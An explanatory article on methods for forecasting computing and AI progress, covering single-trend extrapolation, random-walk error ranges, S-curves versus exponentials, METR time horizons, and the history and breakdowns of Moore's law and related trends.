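# Forecasting computing progress from single trends, linked metrics and structural models

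## What is being forecast, and what are the three ways to forecast it?

A forecast of computing progress is an estimate of how fast, efficient, capable or cheap computers, and the AI models that run on them, will be at a later date. The best-known example is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as an engineer's projection that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Forecasters use three main methods. Some extend the past trend of a single quantity, some project several related quantities together so that the forecasts are consistent with one another, and some model the process behind the improvement, such as the physics of a transistor or the effect of research spending. All three methods require choosing a quantity to measure, because "computing progress" is too vague to forecast by itself.

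### The metrics

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP count doesn't specify the number format, which can use 32, 16 or 8 bits per number. Shorter formats are less precise but faster to process, and the research institute Epoch AI reports that AI developers have been moving towards them. Two chips' speeds are comparable only if they are measured in the same format.

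Memory is measured by its capacity, the number of bytes a device holds, and its bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can pass between the memory and the arithmetic units. Latency is the delay between a request and its result, or between sending data and receiving it. It is separate from bandwidth, since a connection can carry a lot of data per second and still be slow to respond. Energy per operation, in joules, is often given as its reciprocal, FLOP/s per watt, which equals operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman reports up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt for Nvidia's H100 chip, which works out to about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation.

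Loss is a property of the AI model rather than the machine. It measures the model's average prediction error on text or other data, so lower is better. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word-fragment that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 14%.

Cost is the hardest quantity to define, because price-performance, or computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, depends on how both performance and price are measured. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the theoretical 32-bit speed of a GPU (a graphics processor, the type of chip most used for AI) by its purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI takes the AI chips sold in each quarter, multiplies each one's peak speed by the number of bits in its number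 format, and divides the total by what buyers spent. On that measure, price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, used the price of an eight-GPU server divided by eight, and corrected for inflation with a producer price index instead of a consumer one. The two estimates also cover different periods. Over ten years, 30% annual growth compounds to a 14-fold gain and 49% to a 54-fold one, so a reader who does not know which measure a forecaster used could misjudge the gain by a factor of about four.

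None of these metrics can stand for the rest, because they grow at different rates and a gain in one may not improve another. For example, the Computer History Museum's *2015* records that moving parts kept the speed of hard disks far behind their other gains. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running AI models through multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chip price-performance has improved far more slowly, but the price of a benchmark score also reflects better models and software.

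### Growth rates and logarithmic plots

If a metric grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of gᵗ over t years. Its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log g, and its growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year is log₁₀ g.

The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so compute doubles every 0.301 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The table below repeats these steps for other metrics, including the 16-bit speed of AI chips, which grew 36% a year according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The last column only compounds each rate and is not a prediction.

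| Metric | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.40 | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 29 |
| 16-bit speed of AI chips | 1.36 | 2.3 years | 0.13 | 22 |
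| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 rate | 2 | 1 year | 0.30 | 1,024 |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 rate | 1.41 | 2 years | 0.15 | 32 |

On an ordinary graph, growth of this kind looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a metric that grows by a constant factor each year follows a straight line, which can be extended with a ruler. The slope of the line shows the growth rate.

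### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore did more or less that in 1965, when he was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and the magazine *Electronics* asked him to look ten years ahead. The integrated circuit, a set of transistors and other components made together on one piece of silicon, was then new and expensive. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that it would become the cheap way to build electronics. Putting more components on a chip spreads a nearly fixed cost over more of them, but it also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

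Moore based his ten-year forecast on a graph with five points, as Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The first point was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, a single component. The last was a device of about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet released, according to Moore (2006) in *Moore's Law at 40*. The vertical axis was logarithmic in base two, so each step up was a doubling. The points lay close to a line that climbed one step a year, from 2⁰ in 1959 to roughly 2⁶ in 1965. Extending the line another ten years gave 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 components, in 1975.

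Moore checked the result against engineering limits. At the spacing already in use, 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no fundamental barrier in yield or heat. Those checks made the number plausible, but he got it and its date from the trend line. He did not claim much accuracy for the forecast, and said in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, that precision had not mattered to his argument about cheap electronics.

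The most complex chip on his 1975 graph was an Intel memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), with about 32,000 components. The component count had grown about 500-fold in ten years, and the forecast was too high by a factor of two. The count had doubled every 13 months or slightly more, instead of every 12. The error is hardly visible on the logarithmic plot because it is only one doubling out of sixteen.

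Tuomi, however, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calls the 1975 figure wrong because no chip had 65,000 components, and the CCD memory, which Intel soon withdrew, was probably not the cheapest per component either. Mollick (2006) adds that Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that no product of those years came near the limit of what was possible. He had therefore forecast the level of complexity with the lowest cost per component, then tested the forecast against the highest level. It did very well as a forecast of the highest complexity, but the graph is much weaker evidence for the claim about minimum cost.

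For the 1975 revision, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took a different approach and separated the growth in components per chip into its sources. Since 1959, chip area had grown about 20-fold and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of about 640. Yearly doubling implied a total factor of about 65,000, which left a factor of roughly 100 to explain. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better use of the space between components. Components in a charge-coupled device (CCD) already sat side by side with almost no space left to recover, so he expected at most another factor of four from this source. Without it, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

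Moore delayed the change in slope because he knew that Intel was developing larger CCD memories, which would keep the old pace going for a while. They never reached the market because alpha particles from the packaging corrupted the stored bits, so the slope changed at once. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) thought he should have extended the trends in area and line width straight from the 32,000-component chip. A 640-fold gain in sixteen years is a doubling about every 1.7 years, and that slope fitted the next two decades better than the two-year rule he had announced.

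### What goes under the name of Moore's law

Moore's original claim was about the number of components per chip at the minimum cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips instead. Tuomi traces how others then extended the name to an 18-month doubling of transistors, then of a chip's processing power, then of computing power in general, and finally to an 18-month halving of the price of computing. Moore denied ever having said 18 months. The figure may come from an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds.

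Each version needs its own evidence. Processing power depends on how quickly and how well a chip uses its transistors, and the price of computing also depends on software, other hardware and the market. While Dennard scaling held, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so mixing up the versions did little harm, but it matters more now. Even shortening the doubling time from two years to 18 months raises the gain over a decade from 32-fold to 100-fold.

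### Three answers to one question

The quantity to forecast is the cost of a unit of computing in ten years, in constant dollars. A unit is a chip's capacity to perform a fixed number of bit-operations per second (its operations per second times the bits in each number). Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025.

Single-trend extrapolation needs only the past values of that one price and the calendar. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the method as

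yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus μτ. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, μ is about −0.40. Ten years take 4.0 off the logarithm, and the cost falls to just under 2% of its present level, or one part in 54, with an error range that depends on the shocks.

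The forecaster can do all this without knowing how a chip works. But the random process, including its drift, has to stay constant, and the evidence for a constant drift is thin. Epoch AI's series covers twelve quarters. Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Over ten years, the first rate would cut the cost of computing by less than half, and the second would cut it a thousandfold.

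Joint projection uses the history of several metrics and the relations between them. For example, a chip's owner pays for electricity as well as hardware. Suppose price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year and energy efficiency at Rahman's 40%. In ten years, the hardware cost of an operation falls 54-fold, but the energy it needs falls only 29-fold. If electricity prices and the working lives of chips do not change, electricity then costs nearly twice as much relative to hardware as it does today. A forecaster who followed only chip prices would expect the total cost to fall faster than it will. The two growth rates come from different sets of chips, so the example is only an illustration. The method relies on the relations between the metrics continuing to hold and on the metrics continuing to move together in the same pattern.

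A structural model is an attempt to represent what makes the price fall. Mack's 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum contains a small example. Over the previous decade, the cost of making a given area of finished silicon had risen by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. Since 1.10 × 0.75 is 0.825, each transistor became about 17% cheaper every year. A joint projection would carry both rates forward, but Mack looked at why the cost per area was rising. Chipmakers had reached the limit of what their light sources could print in one pass, so they were patterning some layers twice and considering three or four passes. More passes make production slower and more expensive, so he expected the cost per area to climb faster. If it rose by more than a third a year while transistors still shrank by 25%, transistors would stop getting cheaper.

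The inputs to a model like this are facts about the mechanism, such as printing passes and defect rates. In an economic model, they might be production volumes or research budgets. The mechanism has to stay constant, but the model allows the growth rate to change. This is how Moore could predict a slowdown in 1975 that he could not have found by extending his 1965 trend line. The forecaster must also identify the causes correctly, and the model is provisional while they are only partly established. Moore's model was provisional in this sense. He gave the right reason for the slowdown but the wrong date, because he was counting on a product that failed.

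Even if all three methods forecast the same 54-fold fall, a buyer would still have to decide how much money to risk on it, and so would need to know what reason there is to believe each forecast.

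## How is one trend turned into a forecast with an error range?

Extending a line on a logarithmic plot gives one number for each future year. A buyer relying on that number also needs to know how far off it could be. Forecasters can estimate this from the scatter of past data around the line, but the error range depends largely on how they interpret that scatter. If last year's price was well above the line, the price may return to the line, or its whole future path may have moved up.

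### Two readings of the same trend

The traditional reading is a fixed straight line with temporary noise:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

As before, y is the natural logarithm of the cost and μ is the drift. The deviation eₜ is independent of the deviations of earlier years. If a factory fire pushes the price of memory chips to twice the trend value, a forecaster using this model expects the price to return to the trend, so the forecast for ten years ahead hardly changes.

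The alternative is to treat the logarithm of the cost, yₜ, as a random walk with drift. In Farmer and Lafond's equation, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, each year starts where the last one ended, then adds the average yearly change μ and a random shock nₜ. After t years the logarithm is y₀ + μt plus the sum of all the shocks, and the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line. If the same fire doubles the current cost, the forecast for ten years ahead doubles too.

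The drift also has to be estimated differently. A regression line uses every point, while the random walk estimate is the average of the yearly changes. When those changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last prices remain, so the estimated drift over m yearly changes is (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m. The points in between show how volatile the series is, but if the random walk is the right model, they contain no further information about the drift.

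A statistical test can distinguish the two readings when the series is long. Technology cost series often have only 15 or 20 points, which is too few, so Farmer and Lafond compare how well each reading forecasts instead. They report that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short horizons.

### Where the error comes from

The forecast for τ years ahead, yₜ + μτ, can go wrong because the drift is only an estimate, and because new shocks arrive after the forecast. If the estimate comes from m past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond show that the variance of the error is

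K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add, so τ years of shocks contribute K²τ. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The error repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

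The two parts of the error variance are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift is the larger part. In a ten-year forecast from a three-year series, such as Epoch AI's on chip price-performance, it accounts for more than three quarters of the error variance, however steady the growth has looked.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. In a short record, the changes may vary unusually little by chance, which would make the error range too narrow. To correct for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails when data are scarce. Under the normal distribution, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. The t distribution raises this to 2.03 with 36 yearly changes and to 2.78 with five.

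Autocorrelation is a further complication. The formula treats each year's shock as independent, but a year of unusually fast progress may tend to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here v is a new shock and θ is the share of it that carries over. If θ is positive, shocks reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling, so errors grow faster. With a long record and a distant horizon, a θ of 0.63 multiplies the error variance by about 1.9 for the same yearly volatility.

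### DRAM, ten years ahead

DRAM is the main working memory of most computers. Farmer and Lafond have 37 years of cost data for it, which give 36 yearly changes. The drift is −0.45, so the cost fell by about 36% in a typical year. The volatility is 0.38. If the shocks are normally distributed, the cost fell by between 7% and 56% in about two years out of three.

Over ten years the drift adds up to −4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, the central forecast is that DRAM becomes 90 times cheaper. This is a median, so the cost is equally likely to end up above or below it. For the error range, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/36, or 12.8. Its square root, 3.57, multiplied by 0.38 gives a standard deviation of 1.36. The 95% range extends 2.03 standard deviations, or 2.76, on either side of −4.5. Converted back from logarithms, the range runs from about 6 times cheaper to about 1,400 times cheaper.

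Suppose the forecaster had only five yearly changes, which gave the same drift and volatility. The central forecast is still 90, but τ²/m rises from 2.8 to 20, and the standard deviation rises from 1.36 to 2.08. That alone would widen the range to between 1.5 and 5,300 times cheaper. The t distribution widens it further, enough to include DRAM becoming more expensive.

| Data and assumption | 95% range for the cost of DRAM after ten years |
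|---|---|
| 36 yearly changes, independent shocks | 6 to 1,400 times cheaper |
| 36 yearly changes, θ = 0.14 | 4 to 2,000 times cheaper |
| 36 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | 2 to 3,700 times cheaper |
| 5 yearly changes, independent shocks | 3.6 times more expensive to 29,000 times cheaper |

The value 0.14 is estimated from DRAM's own history. Farmer and Lafond, who consider estimates from single series unreliable, chose 0.63 for all technologies together. The pessimistic end of the range is a fourfold improvement with 0.14 and a twofold improvement with 0.63.

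### Does the error range hold up?

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts on 53 technologies to test whether real forecast errors follow their formula. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, but many overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated histories of the same lengths, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

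The forecast errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but when shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the two match at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years, and the errors then followed the t distribution closely. The errors also shrank as the number of past changes rose from four to 16, roughly as expected if drift and volatility stay constant.

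The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they were trying to explain. Averaging the estimates from the individual series gave only 0.25, which the same test rejected. So θ may be compensating for something else the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. The width of the range is still right on average for these technologies, but the fitted θ is weak evidence that shocks carry over from year to year.

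The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals, and only four are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although the difference could be chance at horizons up to 11 years.

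Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation. A technology on the line that improves by 5% a year has a volatility of about 0.06. With 36 years of data, its ten-year range runs from 1.1 to 2.5 times cheaper, which is much narrower than DRAM's. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this relationship, but they suggest that investors in technology may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who puts a narrow range on a fast-moving computing metric is going against the pattern in other technologies.

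### Exponential, faster or S-shaped?

The random walk allows for shocks, but it still has a constant drift, which makes the trend exponential. Over long periods that does not fit information technology well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six series: data storage, transmission and calculation speed, each measured both in physical terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They fitted the curve

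y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is now performance, so that it rises. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In all six series λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount.

A curve with a negative λ reaches infinity on a definite date. This is physically impossible, so the trend would have to break down first, and the dates were too uncertain to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues then tried a pair of exponentials with a change of slope between them, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The data ruled out only the simple exponential. All the other curves fit the past data closely, and a statistical score that penalizes extra parameters could not reliably separate them, but their forecasts a few decades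 ahead differed wildly.

The exponential can still be useful for a ten-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond take the long-run acceleration to mean that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less. But because the rate has changed over the long run, adding more history doesn't always improve the forecast. The error formula gives a narrower range for a longer record, which is justified only if the drift stayed the same throughout.

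An S-shaped curve implies the opposite, that growth will slow down. The usual form is the logistic curve,

L / (1 + e^(−r(t − c)))

where L is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and c the midpoint, when the metric reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost exactly exponential. If the ceiling were twice as high and the midpoint one doubling time later, the early part would look the same. Early data can therefore reveal the growth rate, but they say almost nothing about where growth will stop.

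Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted curves of this kind to the number of transistors per square millimetre, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Their baseline was two exponentials, with doubling times of 17 months and then 33 months. A sum of two S-curves, with midpoints around 1979 and 2008, scored −40 on an information criterion, against −26 for the baseline. The criterion rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. A version with six S-curves scored −46. In that version, density went through six cycles, each with at least a tenfold rise over about six years followed by three or more years of little change.

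A random walk produces long runs on one side of a fitted line, because its shocks accumulate. This weakens one of Burg and Ausubel's arguments against the exponential, which is that the deviations from it are autocorrelated, with every chip since 1999 above the line. They compared S-curves with a fixed line and temporary noise, but not with a random walk, so their result doesn't show whether the waves are real features of chipmaking or accumulated chance.

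The precision of their ceiling is also misleading. They estimate a limit of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre for the second of the two waves, with an interval of less than 10% either way. That interval is valid only if the curve is logistic and no further wave follows, but they expect another wave themselves. In what they call a speculative leap, they fit one more S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and project that density will level off after one or possibly two more waves.

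Successive S-curves can combine into an exponential trend as long as new ones keep coming. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes the long exponential trends in computing as many S-curves added together, each from a different innovation. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a similar result for S-curves multiplied together. If their midpoints are evenly spaced, the product keeps growing until the last midpoint and then levels off. A forecaster partway through such a trend can't tell from the data alone whether the current S-curve is the last.

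### Curves that agree until the data run out

The AI evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They put the curve's midpoint in June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's, but METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the time horizon itself, and this gives the latest few models most of the weight.

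The next measurements did not fit that S-curve. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and doubling that every seven months gives roughly an hour in June 2025. In March 2026 METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported. The estimate is imprecise because only five of METR's 228 tasks take that long. METR (2026) had also enlarged its set of tasks since the earlier estimates. But even 8.5 hours is far above what the S-curve allows.

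The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four curve shapes fit the same kind of data equally well, so fit alone cannot show which curve is right. With exponential growth, the 95% interval for when the time horizon passes 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With one of the faster curves, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

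The shape can also depend on how the metric is scaled. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but equal steps on a logarithmic plot of time horizons are not always equal steps in ability, and a bend in the curve may come from the tasks.

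A cleaner test is to fit competing curves, then see which one matches data collected later. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model tries problems and receives rewards for correct answers. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and coding. They then fitted two curves to the scores from the first 200 training steps. The log-linear curve rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, without limit, while the log-sigmoid curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute and approaches a ceiling.

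In the fitted range the two are often almost indistinguishable. The copy trained on both subjects is a good example, with its scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The log-linear curve accounts for 97.7% of the variation and the log-sigmoid for 99.2%. Their published coefficients give these scores:

| Training step | Log-linear curve | Log-sigmoid curve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (end of the fitted range) | 47% | 45% |
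| 350 (end of the extended run) | 55% | 46% |
| 2,000 (extrapolation only) | 79% | 46% |

Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The copy trained on both subjects levelled off, and the log-sigmoid curve predicted its average score better. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The two copies shared a starting model and method, so the better curve depended on the training data. Cheng and colleagues also analyse a simplified model of training, in which both curves closely approximate the true path over a short enough range of compute. A good fit over such a range is therefore no evidence that either curve will hold at higher compute.

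A stop in the trend matters more to a cost forecast at longer horizons. If DRAM improves at its usual rate for five more years and then stops, its cost falls about 9.5-fold and stays there. After ten years, that is still inside the random walk's range of 6-fold to 1,400-fold, so a buyer who had planned for the whole range would be covered. After 20 years, the range starts at about 110-fold, or 23-fold with a θ of 0.63, so the buyer would face a higher cost than any they had planned for.

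## Why should a trend continue, and how often have computing trends broken?

Farmer and Lafond's formula widens a forecast's range to allow for future shocks and errors in estimating the drift, but it assumes that the drift stays the same. Past data alone cannot justify that assumption, so forecasters need another reason to expect a trend to continue. They usually point to the record of similar trends, the many separate ways computers can improve, or the firms that plan their products around the expected pace of improvement.

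### The record of similar trends

A rate of progress that has held for fifty years seems more trustworthy than one that has held for three. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that puts a number on this. Suppose a trend has a fixed chance p of surviving each year, and the forecaster starts out treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n unbroken years, the chance of m more is

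(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A fifty-year trend then has an 84% chance of lasting another ten years, and a three-year trend has a 29% chance.

The weak point of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption about p. Suppose 100 trends each have a 10% chance of breaking every year, however long they have already lasted. After 20 years, about 12 remain. Laplace's rule gives each survivor a 68% chance of lasting another ten years, but the true chance is 35%. The survivors are the trends that people notice and name. Telling whether those 12 are durable or just lucky requires knowing what happened to the other 88. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts have a milder form of this problem, since they removed 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen.

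*Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an analysis by MIT Technology Review, lists five computing trends famous enough to be called laws. Moore's law has slowed and Dennard scaling has ended. Computations per joule (Koomey's law) and the amount of data an optical fibre can carry (Keck's law) are growing more slowly than before, and the density of magnetic storage (Kryder's law) now barely improves. All five trends lasted long enough to be named, so a forecaster who extended one of them by ten years would have done well from most starting dates. The forecasts failed near the end of each trend, when its record was longest and Laplace's rule would have assigned the highest probability to its continuing.

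For example, Kryder and Kim assumed in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?* (2009) that hard disks would keep improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, a small drive with two platters would hold more than 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. Drives of that type actually held about 2 terabytes in 2020, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 20 after eleven years. Kryder was an expert on the technology and had run research at the disk maker Seagate.

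### Which trend is supposed to continue?

Even someone who is sure that the future will resemble the past has to decide in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports the forecast that the first emerald examined after that date will be green and the forecast that it will be blue.

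In computing, a forecast that a metric will grow by 40% a year until 2027 and 10% a year afterwards fits today's data exactly as well as a forecast of 40% forever. Goodman's answer was to prefer words with a history of successful forecasts, such as "green". That rules out artificial descriptions but helps less when several ordinary ones compete, such as the exponentials and S-curves that fit the same chip densities. Scale matters too, because "continuing as before" can reasonably mean that a quantity grows by a constant amount each year or that its logarithm does, and the two soon lead to very different forecasts.

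Real metrics can also change their meaning partway through. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* starts from the Intel 4004, a 1971 processor with 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives 54 billion transistors in 2020, almost exactly the number in Nvidia's A100 chip, released that year. But the 4004 was a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor of a computer, and the A100 is a GPU. A series that follows CPUs in the early years and GPUs in the later ones resembles "grue".

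The A100 is also much larger, at 826 square millimetres against about 12 for the 4004, so some of the growth in transistor count came from using more silicon. Transistor density rose 340,000-fold, doubling every 2.7 years, while the count doubled every two. The two-year figure may be enough for forecasting the largest chip anyone can build, but the 2.7-year figure is more relevant to the cost of a transistor, because a bigger chip uses more silicon and is more likely to contain a defect.

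Even within one company's GPUs, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the metric. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, but only every 2.05 to 3.79 years in the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific programs need. Over ten years, speed would grow 127-fold at the 16-bit rate and about 6-fold at the slowest 64-bit rate. Someone could therefore choose a metric to show either that progress had continued or that it had stalled.

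A metric can also lose its value because people stop reporting it. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on a standard test called HPL. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* that private companies now build large AI clusters and see the test as a distraction. If the most powerful machines are missing from the list, the speeds it records can grow more slowly even if actual computing power is growing as fast as before.

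### Many routes to improvement

Moore attributed the smooth growth in components per chip to larger chips, finer lines and better layouts. A trend with several sources may stay smooth because when one source contributes less in a given year, the others can make up for it.

Suppose k independent routes to improvement each add an average of a per year to the logarithm of the metric, with a standard deviation of s. Total growth then averages ka per year, with a standard deviation of s√k. If ten routes each add an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the total averages 0.40, or 49% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A single route that supplied all the growth, with the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, would have a standard deviation of 0.40.

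This depends on the routes being independent. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

ks²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for the ten routes rises from 0.13 to 0.30. Splitting the same growth among a hundred smaller routes only lowers it to 0.28. DRAM has a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, which is far higher than ten independent routes would produce.

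For decades, many of the routes to progress depended on making transistors smaller. While Dennard scaling held, each reduction in size also improved speed and energy use. When voltages could no longer fall in proportion to size, clock speeds stopped rising and energy efficiency improved more slowly. Koomey and Naffziger, writing in Electronic Design in 2016, describe how chipmakers turned to other routes, such as putting several processor cores on one chip. This made up for part of the loss but did not restore the old growth rates.

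Averaging also smooths only the year-to-year variation. The average can still fall if the routes run out faster than engineers find new ones. A smooth record therefore shows that no single setback dominated in the past, but it is weak evidence of how many routes are left.

### Firms that plan around the trend

Moore called his 1965 line "a wild extrapolation" in a 2015 interview quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. The industry later used it as a schedule, and Schaller (1997) traces in *Moore's Law: Past, Present and Future* how an observation about chips became a target that companies felt they had to meet. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues more generally in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a technological trend, like an institution, lasts because people have an interest in it and expect it to last, not because of any internal logic.

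The mechanism works through planning, because a chipmaker has to choose the performance of a new product years before selling it. If it aims below the expected pace, its rivals will have better chips, and if it aims far above, the machines needed to make the chip and the software that could use it may not exist yet. Equipment makers and software companies face the same choice, and each does best by planning for the pace it expects from the others. Once everyone expects a doubling every two years, no firm gains much by planning for a different pace.

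Researchers and funders also act on these expectations. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), the historian Cyrus Mody describes how American universities, companies and government funders organised their work around keeping up with silicon or finding a successor to it. One of his cases is IBM's long effort to build computers from superconducting switches. IBM ended the main programme in 1983, when silicon was still improving and the switches still seemed too risky. The belief that silicon would keep improving thus weakened the case for its rivals and left more money and talent for silicon.

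In 2014 the chipmaker AMD publicly set out to make its mobile processors 25 times more energy-efficient by 2020, and it achieved a 31.7-fold improvement. This is only weak evidence for coordination, because companies tend to announce goals that their engineers already think they can meet. There is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that firms simply built what Moore had announced. After 1975 the industry officially expected the number of components to double every two years, but it kept doubling about every 1.7 years.

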